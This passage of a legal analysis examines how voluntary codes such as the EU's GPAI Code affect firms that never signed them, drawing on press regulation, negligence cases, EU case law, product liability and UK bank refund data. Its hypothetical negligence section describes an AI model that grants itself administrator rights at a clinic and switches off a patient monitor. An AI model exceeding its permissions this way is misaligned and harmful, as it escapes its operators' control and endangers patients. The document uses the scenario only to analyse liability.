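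The large publishers did not join a recognised regulator. Most national newspapers objected to state-backed press regulation, so they joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which the industry had set up in 2014 and which never applied for recognition. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handled complaints through their own systems. In October 2016 the Panel recognised another regulator, IMPRESS, but its members were mostly small publishers. The rules on exemplary damages were in force by then, but they do not seem to have persuaded any large publisher to join a recognised regulator.

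Section 40 never took effect, because it needed a ministerial order that no government made. After a public consultation, the government announced in March 2018 that it would seek repeal, citing the risk to a free press and the progress of self-regulation since the inquiry. The Media Act 2024 repealed the section. Campaigners for victims of press intrusion opposed this, arguing that few ordinary people can afford to sue a newspaper and that any publisher could have avoided the rule by joining a recognised regulator. They were right about the cost of suing, but section 40 would have helped claimants regardless of their wealth or the strength of their case. It would also have made an accurate newspaper pay for not joining a regulator, a choice that had no bearing on whether its report was true.

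Nobody can know whether the large publishers would still have refused to join an approved regulator if section 40 had been in force. Some might have joined after winning a case and still having to pay ruinous legal costs.

### Australian telecoms companies and codes they never signed

Australia went further and let a regulator make an industry's own code binding on an outsider. Under the Telecommunications Act 1997, an industry body can write a code and submit it for registration to the regulator, now the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). Before registering it, ACMA checks, among other things, that the body represents that part of the industry and that the public has had a chance to comment. In the Act's original design, following a registered code was voluntary until ACMA was satisfied that a company was breaching it. Section 121 then allowed ACMA to direct that company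 to comply, whether or not it had signed the code or belonged to the body that wrote it. A company that disobeyed the direction risked a financial penalty.

Suppose a phone company, Callow, never joined the industry body. The registered code requires sellers to give customers a written summary of each contract, but Callow explains its contracts by phone and has surveys showing that its customers understand them better than its competitors' customers do. Under the Online Safety Act's approach, Callow could defend its method. Under section 121, ACMA may direct Callow to follow the code but does not have to, so Callow might use the surveys to persuade it not to. Once ACMA had issued a direction, the surveys would be no defence and Callow would have to send out the summaries.

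The direction gave a company a warning before any penalty, but it also slowed enforcement. In 2025 the Australian government introduced a bill to let ACMA enforce registered codes without issuing a direction first.

The European Commission's former power to give the GPAI Code general validity was broader than section 121 in one respect, because the Commission could have used it for every provider at once without finding that any had done wrong. It was also vaguer, because section 121 set out exactly what a direction would mean for Callow.

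### What decides where the burden falls

Suppose that each firm has its own method and that the evidence about whether it works is evenly balanced:

| Law | What brings the rule into play | Result if the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's 2018 statute | A firm claims the defence | A firm outside the frameworks wins, because the customer has not proved negligence |
| Online Safety Act, sections 23 and 49 | A platform uses other measures | No rule against the platform, but it breaks the law if it kept no record |
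| Road Traffic Act, section 38(7) | Someone departs from the Highway Code | Whichever side already had the burden of proof loses |
| 1974 Act, section 17 | The prosecution proves a departure from an approved code | The employer loses |
| Crime and Courts Act, section 40 (never in force) | A publisher is outside a recognised regulator | The publisher avoids damages but pays both sides' costs |
| Australian Telecommunications Act, section 121 (original design) | ACMA finds a breach of a registered code | The method is no defence once ACMA issues a direction |

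The most important difference is how each law words the consequences of departing from a code. Under section 17, a disputed matter "shall be taken as proved", and an employer can lose a trial because of those words. The Online Safety Act requires a platform to explain itself in detail but has no equivalent phrase. The AI Act is closer to the Online Safety Act on this point, which supports reading "shall demonstrate" as a burden of explanation. This comparison is not conclusive, because EU judges do not have to interpret an EU regulation according to British drafting habits.

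It also matters whether a firm has to comply with the code itself or with the legal duty behind it. Tarrow must prove that it met regulation 11, and the photo site must explain how it meets its duty under the Online Safety Act. Callow, after a direction, must comply with the code itself. Norwick is in the same position as Tarrow and the photo site because it has to satisfy Article 55.

How much weight a legislature gives a code depends partly on who wrote or approved it. HSE's codes need a minister's consent, and Ofcom's normally go before Parliament. This public approval makes it easier to justify using the codes against firms that never agreed to them. Private guidance has less weight, but *Health and safety guidance, codes of practice, approved codes of practice*, a briefing by the law firm Howes Percival, reports that safety authorities often cite trade associations' guidance in enforcement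 cases, even against employers that are not members. Such guidance cannot reverse the burden of proof under section 17, so the authority still has to show that the employer broke the law.

When a code has no signatories, a firm is judged only on its conduct. An employer who publicly opposes an approved safety code is still safe from section 17 if it installs the gate the code recommends. When firms can sign a code, their formal status may not match their conduct. Under section 40, a newspaper that had not joined a recognised regulator would have paid the same costs whether it was reckless or had stricter standards than any such regulator.

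The GPAI Code has official approval, and firms can also sign it. If Norwick gave up its simulation and carried out every measure in the Safety and Security chapter without signing, it would have nothing to prove under a rule like section 17. The Commission would still expect an explanation because Norwick had not signed, though a short one might be enough.

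## How do courts use a code against a firm that never adopted it?

Some statutes reverse the burden of proof, but in most lawsuits no law fixes the weight of a code, so the judge or jury decides how much the defendant's departure from it matters. American courts generally let claimants cite a code against a firm that never adopted it, as evidence of what careful firms do. The leading cases concern tugs, playgrounds, hospitals and gravel, so a lawyer can apply them to an AI developer only by analogy.

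### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale caught them off New Jersey. Each lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of what they heard. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* missed the forecasts because the only radios on board were the masters' own, and neither worked.

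In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that tugs without radios were unseaworthy, even though only one line supplied its tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it warned of dangers that a crew could learn about in no other way.

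Hand still gave custom some weight, because he accepted that in most cases reasonable prudence is common prudence. A defendant who did what everyone else did therefore has a good argument, though not a conclusive one. A claimant can also rely on a precaution that only a few firms take. Some owners had thought radios necessary, and Hand said they were right and the others were "too slack".

Norwick could use this reasoning too, because its simulation may be better than the tests in the GPAI Code even though it is unusual, as radios were in 1928. Neither Norwick nor a claimant could win merely by showing how many other developers run the Code's tests.

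The claimants in *Hooper* also had unusually good evidence that the missing radios had caused the loss. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter if he had received a report like that evening's forecast. Someone suing Norwick would need to show that the omitted test would have revealed the problem, and that Norwick would then have fixed the model or held it back.

### Standards that the defendant had not adopted

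A firm can object to a written standard because it never agreed to it. A South Carolina school district raised this objection after a nine-year-old pupil, Ginger Sierra, slipped on a metal monkey bar in 1994 and broke her leg, damaging the growth plate. The school had lowered the bar, and children had started walking along it, although it had no handrails or grit. Her lawyers wanted to cite playground guidelines from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, and standards from ASTM, a private standards body. The trial judge excluded both because they did not bind the district, which had not adopted them. The jury then found for the district.

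In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a majority of the South Carolina Supreme Court held that a claimant may use industry safety standards to establish what care the defendant owed, whether or not the defendant had adopted them. It found that excluding the standards was a serious enough error to require a new trial. The majority cited a Pennsylvania case, *Walheim v. Kirkpatrick* (1982), in which the court allowed trampoline standards as evidence against defendants who did not know the standards existed.

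The school district had adopted the guidelines in part, though, since it required new playground equipment to meet them. The majority relied on this when it rejected the district's argument that the guidelines were irrelevant to old equipment. The one dissenting judge thought nobody had shown that the guidelines applied to old equipment. Norwick would face a similar difficulty if it ran the Code's tests on one model and claimed they were irrelevant to another.

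In *Diaz v. New York Downtown Hospital* (2002), New York's highest court gave professional guidelines no weight. A hospital technician had sexually assaulted a patient during an ultrasound while the two were alone, and she sued the hospital for negligent supervision. Her expert cited guidelines from two national radiology bodies, which recommended that a woman be present at such examinations. The court objected that the guidelines were only recommendations, and that one of the bodies had said its guidelines "are not rules". The expert had also given no evidence that any hospital followed them. The court upheld the pretrial dismissal of her claim.

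The two decisions can be reconciled by looking at the evidence in each case. The pupil's lawyers had evidence that schools received the guidelines and that this district used them when it bought equipment, whereas the patient's expert relied almost entirely on the text. A claimant who cited the GPAI Code against Norwick would therefore need to show what developers do in practice. The list of signatories would help a little, but it shows only that those companies promised to run the tests. Testimony from engineers who had run them would be much stronger evidence.

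Even a code that developers widely follow does not settle a case. The New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Lemery v. O'Shea Dennis, Inc* (1972) gives trial judges broad discretion over whether to admit an advisory code. The South Carolina Bar's model jury instruction, *§ 32-21 Products Liability* (2016), says jurors may consider voluntary codes but must not treat them as conclusive. This also limits the protection for firms that follow a code. In *Halls v. Kiyici*, a 2013 New York medical case, the appeals court held that the judge should have told the jury that following guidelines did not in itself amount to good medical practice. A signatory of the GPAI Code could likewise follow it and still lose a negligence case.

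### A negligence claim against Norwick

Suppose an American clinic uses Norwick's model to maintain its computer network. The model gives itself administrator rights and switches off a patient monitor. The patient suffers brain damage, and the family sues Norwick for negligence. Signatories of the Code's Safety and Security chapter generally have to test their models themselves and bring in independent evaluators, but Norwick relied only on its simulation.

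A judge would probably let the jury hear about the Code's rule on outside evaluators, because the chapter covers loss of control over a model and this accident is at least close to what it aims to prevent. In *Elledge* too, the expert would have testified that the guidelines addressed the type of injury the pupil suffered. If the model had instead given the patient a wrong drug dose because of an arithmetic mistake, the chapter would be much less relevant, because it concerns systemic risks, not every harm software can cause.

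The family would then have to show that careful developers use outside evaluators and that an evaluator would probably have noticed the behaviour. Norwick could reply with its own records. If the model had completed 4,000 maintenance tasks in the simulation without exceeding its permissions, a jury might well find that Norwick had been careful. If it had exceeded them in 12 tasks and Norwick had released it anyway, the family would hardly need the Code to show that Norwick had been careless.

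Norwick's refusal to sign would add little to either side's case. The pupil's negligence claim was about a slippery bar without handrails, not the district's failure to adopt the guidelines. Norwick's reasons for refusing might matter more. Its defense would be weaker if an internal email showed that it refused because outside evaluators cost too much, and stronger if a memo showed that the simulation found more faults than the evaluators did.

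### The German association that sued an outsider

A German trade association tried to enforce its code, which restricted gifts at industry events, directly against a company that was not a member. The association argued that the company had competed unfairly by breaking the code at one of its events. An appeal court agreed, but in September 2010 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, reversed that decision.

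*Binden Verbandsrichtlinien auch aussenstehende Nichtmitglieder* (Wickert, 2011) reports that the judges held that an association's rules may show what firms in an industry usually do, but that a firm does not act unfairly merely by doing something else. They warned that courts would restrict competition to a worrying degree if they turned usual practice into a norm. A code could at most indicate unfairness, and the court still had to judge the conduct under the statute.

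Hand was dealing with an industry whose habits were too lax, whereas the German judges worried that established firms might write strict rules and use the courts to impose them on competitors. Norwick could raise the same concern if a signatory sued it in Germany for ignoring the GPAI Code. The signatory might not win even if it proved that Norwick had broken the AI Act. The Bundesgerichtshof (2015), building on the 2010 ruling, held that breaking a law is not automatically unfair competition if that law does not regulate conduct in the market.

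### When a public body departs from official guidance

Public bodies have less freedom than private firms to ignore a code. The leading English case, *Munjaz*, concerned the rules for secluding patients (confining them alone under supervision) at Ashworth, a high-security psychiatric hospital. The health secretary's code of practice, issued under section 118 of the Mental Health Act 1983, required a doctor to review a patient's seclusion every four hours, or 42 times a week. Ashworth's policy required only three medical reviews a week once a patient had been secluded for longer than a week.

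A patient, Munjaz, challenged the policy. The Court of Appeal held that a hospital could depart from the code only for a good reason relating to the individual patient. The House of Lords reversed that decision by three votes to two in October 2005. According to Foster's *One Code to rule them all, one code to bind them*, Lord Bingham regarded the code as guidance, not instruction, but thought a hospital should depart from it only for "cogent reasons". Lord Hope added that the hospital had to set out its reasons clearly, logically and convincingly.

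Ashworth had such reasons, because the code was for hospitals in general and did not address the particular problems of high-security hospitals or of patients whom staff had to seclude for more than a few days. Lord Steyn, dissenting, thought that hospitals should not be able to adopt a policy of departing from the code, and that the majority had reduced the protection of very vulnerable people.

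The "cogent reasons" test does not apply directly to Norwick. The House of Lords was reviewing a public authority's power over people it detained, and it gave the code great weight partly because a minister had issued it after consultation and a parliamentary procedure. Norwick is a private company, and independent experts wrote the GPAI Code. The test still shows what a persuasive gap analysis would look like. Norwick would do well to argue, as Ashworth did, that the general guidance does not fit its circumstances, and to have evidence for this.

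The European Commission has a comparable duty. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not depart from its own guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons that are consistent with equal treatment. Its AI guidelines accept that a provider can comply without following the Code, so officials could not refuse to consider Norwick's simulation without giving such reasons.

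### How far does EU case law reach a signed code?

The EU's rule on non-binding texts comes from *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), a Belgian dispute over compensation for occupational disease that involved two Commission recommendations from the 1960s. The Court of Justice of the EU held that recommendations do not create rights that individuals can rely on in court, but that national courts "are bound to take them into consideration", especially when they help to interpret national law that implements them or when they supplement binding EU rules. Hubkova (2021) notes that the Court later applied the same duty to a recommendation from the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, and criticises the Court for doing so "quite mechanically".

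The GPAI Code is not a recommendation of this kind, because no EU institution or agency adopted it as one. A claimant could try to bring it within *Grimaldi* by citing the Commission's finding that it is adequate, or its guidelines, which refer to the Code throughout. This argument is plausible but uncertain. In *Expedia* (2012), a competition case, the Court held that a national authority may take account of a Commission notice but does not have to. Even if *Grimaldi* applied, a judge would only have to consider the Code, and could still find that Norwick's testing was good enough.

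Harmonised standards have a stronger status. James Elliott Construction bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to go under the floors of a youth centre it was building in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, cracks made the building unusable, and repairs cost €1.5 million. An Irish court found that the rock breached the national version of a European standard, in particular because of its sulphur content. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's judges what legal status that standard had.

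In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the harmonised standard at issue "forms part of EU law", although a private body had written it. Products that met the standard were presumed to conform. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published the reference in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers could prove compliance by other means, but that did not change the standard's status.

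Some of this reasoning fits the GPAI Code, since the AI Office launched the drafting and the Commission assessed the result. But the Code carries no presumption of conformity, which the Court relied on heavily in *James Elliott*. A court would therefore have to extend that judgment considerably to treat the Code as part of EU law.

Such an extension might not help a claimant much. The Court held that the standard's test methods and presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the rock met the contract, because the EU rules concerned market access and did not harmonise the law of sale. By the same reasoning, a customer suing Norwick for breach of contract could use tests outside the Code to prove that the model was faulty. Norwick could offer its simulation as evidence in reply, and a signatory could not require the judge to presume that its model was sound.

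### When a signatory breaks its promise

Signing a code creates a risk that non-signatories avoid. A company that tells the public it follows a code but doesn't may have deceived its customers, even if no law required the conduct it promised.

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Google of falsely claiming to follow the voluntary code of the Network Advertising Initiative, an industry group. The code required members to disclose how they collected and used data, and the FTC alleged that Google had not made the required disclosures. The FTC also alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the browser's default settings would block its tracking cookies, and had then placed the cookies anyway. Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle the whole case, without admitting wrongdoing.

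An advertising company outside the group could not have faced that count, because it would not have claimed to follow the code. It could still have faced the other accusations if it had made the same statements about Safari. The size of the payment also depended on an FTC order from an earlier privacy case, which already barred Google from misrepresenting its compliance with privacy programmes. The FTC can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an order, but usually not for a first deception.

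EU consumer law is more specific. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a business can mislead consumers by advertising that it is bound by a code and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in it, if the breach is likely to affect what consumers buy. A promise to publish a document by a certain date would easily qualify as firm and verifiable, but a promise to take "appropriate" care of a risk might not. The directive also bans businesses from falsely claiming to have signed a code.

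A developer that signs the GPAI Code and advertises that it has therefore takes on a liability that Norwick does not have. But if Norwick makes a similar promise, such as stating on its website that outside experts test every model, and they don't, it faces the same liability as a signatory that breaks the Code.

### Proving that software is defective

A victim who cannot prove carelessness may soon have another claim in Europe. The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. So the older rules still govern a model that Norwick released in November.

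Suppose the accident with the patient monitor happens in Europe and involves a model released in 2027. The family must still prove that the product was defective, that the patient suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A chart titled *EU Product Liability Directive 101* lists factors that courts consider, including a product's ability to learn after release, relevant safety requirements, and recalls. The family could cite the Code, which is not on the list, as evidence of the safety that people expect from a capable model.

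Much of the Code would be weak evidence that a model was defective, because it describes how a company should work, not how safe a model should be. According to the European Commission's October report, Measure 8.2 requires signatories to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. A jury in a negligence case would want to know if Norwick had given its safety engineers too little computing time. But a team can release a safe or a dangerous model whether or not it is well funded, so test results would be much stronger evidence of whether the model was defective.

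The directive can also make proof easier. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that injured people can ask a court for access to relevant evidence held by the manufacturer. The family could ask for Norwick's gap analysis and simulation records. If Norwick failed to disclose evidence as ordered, the court would presume that the model was defective. The court may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that a defect is likely. Norwick may rebut either presumption.

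Another presumption applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The Code is voluntary, so departing from it cannot trigger this presumption. The family might argue instead that Norwick broke Article 55 of the AI Act, which is mandatory, and use the Code to show what Article 55 requires. Norwick would reply that Article 55 governs how providers manage systemic risks to the Union and is not a product safety rule that protects individual patients. The family's argument is reasonable, but it requires showing that Article 55 counts as a product safety requirement and that Norwick breached it, and both points are contestable.

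These rules are the same whether or not a firm signs the code. A signatory that followed every measure would still be liable if its model was defective, because taking care is not in itself a defence to strict liability.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive makes companies that sell AI agents under their own brand liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. If the clinic had bought the model inside another company's branded product, the family could therefore sue the supplier, but the clinic could not use the directive to recover its lost income.

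National parliaments must also turn the directive into law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so an Austrian family would have to rely on existing law until parliament acted.

Each country's own law still governs negligence claims. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules. Revived rules could specify how much weight a court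 should give the GPAI Code when the defendant never signed it.

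## Do customers, counterparties and investors penalise non-signatories?

A regulator must find a breach before it can fine a non-signatory, but customers can leave for any reason. The best evidence on whether they do comes from British banking. For more than five years, some large banks had signed a code on refunding fraud victims and others had not, and a regulator published what each bank paid back.

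### The UK code on refunding fraud victims

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks victims into sending money themselves, often by posing as their bank or a seller. British law gave these victims little help, because a bank must normally carry out a payment that its customer has authorised. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023).

The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set up a group of industry and consumer representatives in 2018 to write a voluntary code. The code came into force in May 2019 and promised refunds to fraud victims who had acted appropriately, according to the PSR's *The Contingent Reimbursement Model (CRM) Code*. Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Metro Bank, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander and Starling signed at the start, and the Co-operative Bank and Virgin Money joined later, as the consumer organisation Which? reports in *Which banks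 are worst at refunding fraud victims?* Four of the fourteen largest banking groups did not sign. These were AIB, Danske Bank, Monzo and TSB. The Co-operative Bank and Metro Bank withdrew in March 2024, seven months before compulsory refunds replaced the code.

TSB (2020) told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in written evidence that it had not signed the code because its own Fraud Refund Guarantee protected its customers better. It supported compulsory minimum standards, provided that banks could exceed them and fund their own refunds, but it did not want to pay into a central pot that would finance refunds at other banks. Which?'s *TSB will refund ALL scam victims* (2019) reported that the guarantee would begin on 14 April 2019, six weeks before the code, and would cover every innocent victim, even those who had handed their details to a criminal.

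TSB also claimed to have refunded over 99% of cases, against 38% at the signatories. The comparison is probably unfair to the signatories, because the two figures seem to measure different things. TSB's *Tackling fraud together* (2022) openly compares the share of claims refunded by TSB (97%) with the share of losses refunded across the sector (42%). A bank that refunds ninety-nine frauds of £100 and refuses one of £10,100 has refunded 99% of claims but slightly less than half of the losses.

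In the same publication, Paul Davis, TSB's director of fraud, who had helped create the code before joining the bank, made a commercial case for the guarantee. He argued that refusing to reimburse a victim also costs money, because the customer may leave or complain, and banks employ large teams to justify refusals. A bank that pays for nearly every fraud also has a strong reason to prevent it. TSB advertised the guarantee heavily.

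Critics had predicted that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. TSB denied that this had happened and claimed that its fraud losses were below the industry average. But according to the regulator's figures for 2022, TSB's customers reported losing £348 to APP fraud for every £1 million they sent, the highest rate among the fourteen groups. This doesn't prove the critics right, because the number of frauds per million payments at TSB was about average, banks disagreed about what to count as fraud, and people who expect a refund have more reason to report a loss.

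### What the ombudsman expected of banks outside the code

Customers who were refused a refund could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in each case. It must consider the law, regulators' guidance, relevant codes of practice and, where appropriate, good industry practice. A code can therefore affect a bank that never signed it, but the ombudsmen did not use every code in the same way.

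TSB did not sign the refund code, but its own guarantee gave the ombudsman a standard that was stricter in places. Miss F, a TSB customer, paid £7,000 for a piece of art in 2023 and never received the royalties she expected. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5835894*, the ombudsman wrote that TSB had not signed the code, "so I can't apply its provisions", and considered her complaint under the guarantee instead. She lost because she had not shown that the gallery was a fraud, and the guarantee did not cover disappointing purchases. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5728087* held that TSB should refund another customer, Ms E, for her card payments under the guarantee, although the code did not cover card payments.

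Mrs B paid £31,000 from her Monzo account to a company that claimed to resell mobile phones. Monzo had not signed the code either, but it told the ombudsman that it was committed to applying the code's principles to her complaint. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6039208* therefore examined whether Monzo had applied them fairly, and found that it had not. Monzo had argued that she had no reasonable basis for trusting the investment, and the ombudsman disagreed. She still received nothing, because the evidence about whose money it was and how much had been returned was too confused to establish her loss.

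In *DRN-5094103*, the Financial Ombudsman Service held Revolut, an electronic money firm, to a code it had neither signed nor offered to follow. Revolut's customer, Mr A, had lost money to one fraud when a second criminal offered to recover it for a fee. Mr A made six card payments to a cryptocurrency exchange over five days in May 2023, the last of them for £5,000. The code, published in 2017 by BSI, the British standards body, recommended that firms look out for unusual payments. BSI had withdrawn it in 2022, but the ombudsman still treated it as a starting point for the minimum standards of good practice, and found that Revolut should have questioned Mr A before the sixth payment. Revolut had to refund only half of that payment, £2,500 plus interest, because the ombudsman found that Mr A should have been more suspicious.

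The ombudsman had other grounds besides the BSI code. Revolut's contract required it to make further checks where regulation called for them, the financial regulator's principles also supported such checks, and in practice all banks and similar firms already monitored payments for fraud.

These decisions are consistent because the codes contained different things. The refund code was mainly a promise to pay, and an ombudsman could not hold TSB to a promise that other banks had made. The BSI code described how a careful firm spots fraud, which is useful for judging any firm. The GPAI Code has both kinds of content. An official could reasonably cite its methods for evaluating a model when judging Norwick's simulation, but Norwick never made the Code's commitment to send the AI Office a framework in a particular form.

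Banks that signed the refund code were more likely to lose ombudsman complaints than banks that did not. Between April and June 2024 the ombudsman upheld 49% of complaints that fell under the code and 36% of those that did not, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud and scam complaints hit highest ever level* (2024). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The cost of doing the right thing* (2023) inferred from earlier figures that the ombudsman was holding signatories to higher standards than non-signatories.

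The gap is hard to interpret precisely, because a complaint could fall outside the code even at a signatory bank, for instance if the money had gone abroad. Banks also decided which victims to refund before anyone complained, so a bank that refunded all the clear cases would leave only doubtful ones for the ombudsman, while one that refused nearly everybody would leave strong ones too. But the direction of the gap fits the ombudsman's explanation that customers whose cases fell outside the code had "less recourse for reimbursement" (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2023).

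### Did signing predict better treatment?

The Payment Systems Regulator published the share of losses that each large bank refunded, leaving out refunds that the ombudsman had ordered. The figures come from its *Authorised push payment (APP) fraud performance report* (2023), *Authorised push payment (APP) scams performance report* (2024) and *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). The last column covers only payments made before 7 October 2024, in cases closed in 2024.

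| Banking group | Signed the refund code? | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide | Yes | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| TSB | No | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Barclays | Yes | 70% | 72% | 77% |
| NatWest | Yes | 62% | 76% | 75% |
| Santander | Yes | 63% | 73% | 73% |
| Metro Bank | Until March 2024 | 42% | 46% | 70% |
| HSBC | Yes | 73% | 76% | 68% |
| Clydesdale/Virgin Money | Yes | 38% | 68% | 67% |
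| Co-operative Bank | Until March 2024 | 54% | 49% | 62% |
| Starling | Yes | 37% | 48% | 55% |
| Lloyds | Yes | 49% | 55% | 49% |
| AIB | No | 10% | 9% | 31% |
| Monzo | No | 22% | 17% | 25% |
| Danske Bank | No | 20% | 13% | 24% |

TSB's figure for 2022 is slightly too high, because the bank could not separate out the refunds that the ombudsman had ordered.

Signing predicted higher refunds at most banks. AIB, Monzo and Danske, which had not signed, refunded a smaller share of losses than every signatory in each of the three periods. TSB had not signed either, but it refunded a larger share than any signatory in 2022 and 2023. Signatories refunded 68% of losses in 2023 and non-signatories 48%, but the non-signatory figure falls to 17% without TSB. No non-signatory refunded close to 48%, so customers who knew only that a bank had not signed could not tell whether its refunds would be very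 high or very low.

A bank's signature on the code was also a weak guide to how its refunds compared with those of other signatories. In 2022 Nationwide refunded 78% of losses and Starling 37%, though both had made the same promise. The regulator concluded that the code had improved refunds without making them consistent.

Whether signing caused the higher refunds is less certain, since banks that already meant to refund victims had less to lose by signing. The two banks that withdrew provide only weak evidence. If the code alone had kept their refund rates up, the rates should have fallen after March 2024, but both were higher in the 2024 figures than in 2023. However, the 2024 figures include payments made before the banks left, and compulsory refunds were only months away. The regulator also declined to compare individual firms across the years because the last period was incomplete.

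From 7 October 2024 the law required all payment firms, not only the code's signatories, to refund victims, with limited exceptions. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. Over the next twelve months they returned 88% of the money lost in cases that the rules covered. About 81,000 of the 269,000 claims fell outside the rules, so the improvement for victims as a whole was smaller. The consultants Frontier Economics found that the overall refund rate rose from 54% to 65%, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. TSB's guarantee, which had been the most generous arrangement, stopped applying to new payments the day before the rules began.

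### Few customers seem to have chosen a bank by its refunds

Refunds do not seem to have driven customers' choice of bank in 2022, since that would have favoured TSB over Monzo. TSB was among the three banks with the largest net losses of customers through Britain's account-switching service that year, as Jenkin (2023) reported in *Revealed*. Monzo, which refunded 22% of losses in 2022, had a net gain of 6,038 customers between July and September, according to *Current Account Switch Service sees highest number of switches in Q4 2022*.

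A year later the two banks had changed places. TSB had one of the four highest net gains between July and September 2023, according to *The Current Account Switch Service hits 10 million total switches* (2024), and Monzo had a net loss of 3,197. But Santander, which had signed the code, went from a net gain of 29,105 to a net loss of 27,604 between the same two quarters, according to the Current Account Switch Service's *CASS Dashboard Q4 2023* (2024), while its refund rate rose from 63% to 73%. Customers were switching for some other reason, probably the cash rewards banks offered.

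Customers also had little information about how banks' refund rates compared, because the regulator did not publish them until October 2023, after all of these quarters had ended. Few people think about fraud when they open an account anyway. Customers who were refused a refund may well have left in anger, as Davis argued, but there were too few of them to show up in these totals. The switching figures therefore give no sign of a large penalty for non-signatories, though they don't rule out a small one.

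### When the customer is a central bank

Professional counterparties are better placed to insist on a signature. Central banks and market participants wrote the FX Global Code, a voluntary code for currency trading, after regulators fined several large banks over attempts to manipulate exchange rates. The full code, published in May 2017, covers matters such as how dealers handle orders and confidential information. A firm adopts it by signing a public Statement of Commitment.

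Central banks gave the statement commercial value. The Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Reserve Bank of Australia, among others, committed to the code and told banks trading currency with them that they expected the same. The committees where central banks and dealers discuss the market also made adherence a condition of membership. A dealer that refused could therefore lose both an important customer and its committee membership, although it had broken no law. It would also have had little chance to argue that its own rules were just as good, because a customer can take its business elsewhere without having to justify the decision.

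This pressure works only on firms that want something from a central bank. The large dealers signed quickly, but asset managers and ordinary companies, which seldom trade with central banks, were much slower. The committee that maintains the code has spent years trying to persuade them to sign.

A firm that refused to sign the FX Global Code had less to fear from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) than from its largest customers. The FCA recognised the code in 2019, under a scheme for industry codes in markets that its detailed rules do not cover. Senior staff and many other employees of financial firms must observe "proper standards of market conduct", and the FCA says that following a recognised code will tend to show that they have. Recognised codes remain voluntary, however. A firm outside them can meet the standard in other ways, and the FCA does not presume that a currency trader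 who departs from the code has done wrong.

### Investors and "comply or explain"

Listed companies in Britain do not sign the corporate governance code, but they must report each year whether they complied with it and explain any departure. The code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. In theory, investors read the explanations and sell the shares of companies that give poor reasons.

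Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined the annual reports of 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004, recording which provisions of the code each company followed and how informative its explanations for departures were. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations containing very little information. This suggests that investors were not penalising poor explanations, since penalties would have given companies good reason to write better ones.

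In a related paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno compared the quality of the explanations with the companies' performance. Companies that departed from the code for good reasons did exceptionally well and outperformed those that complied fully. The result is encouraging for a firm like Norwick, which has thought hard about why it does something different. But well-run companies may be better at knowing when a rule does not suit them, so the result does not show that departing from a code improves performance.

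MacNeil and Li (2006) studied share prices, mainly those of FTSE 100 companies that departed from the code year after year. They found that investors' tolerance was linked to past share performance, and suggested that investors used financial performance as a substitute for judging the explanations. If so, a profitable company can give poor explanations for years without much trouble, and investors start to read them closely only when profits fall.

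### Is there a commercial penalty for refusing the GPAI Code?

Nobody knows yet whether developers lose business by refusing to sign the GPAI Code. No regulator collects sales or contract figures by signatory, as the PSR did with refunds. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is scattered and mostly indirect.

The behaviour of two signatories suggests that a missing signature does not disqualify a supplier. In September 2025 Amazon added new models from Alibaba and DeepSeek to its cloud service, which already offered an earlier DeepSeek model, and Microsoft added xAI's Grok 4 to its own. Both companies had signed the whole Code a few weeks earlier, and both have the staff to investigate what they resell. Their decisions are evidence against a boycott, but they may have asked these developers for extra assurances in private, so milder kinds of caution cannot be ruled out.

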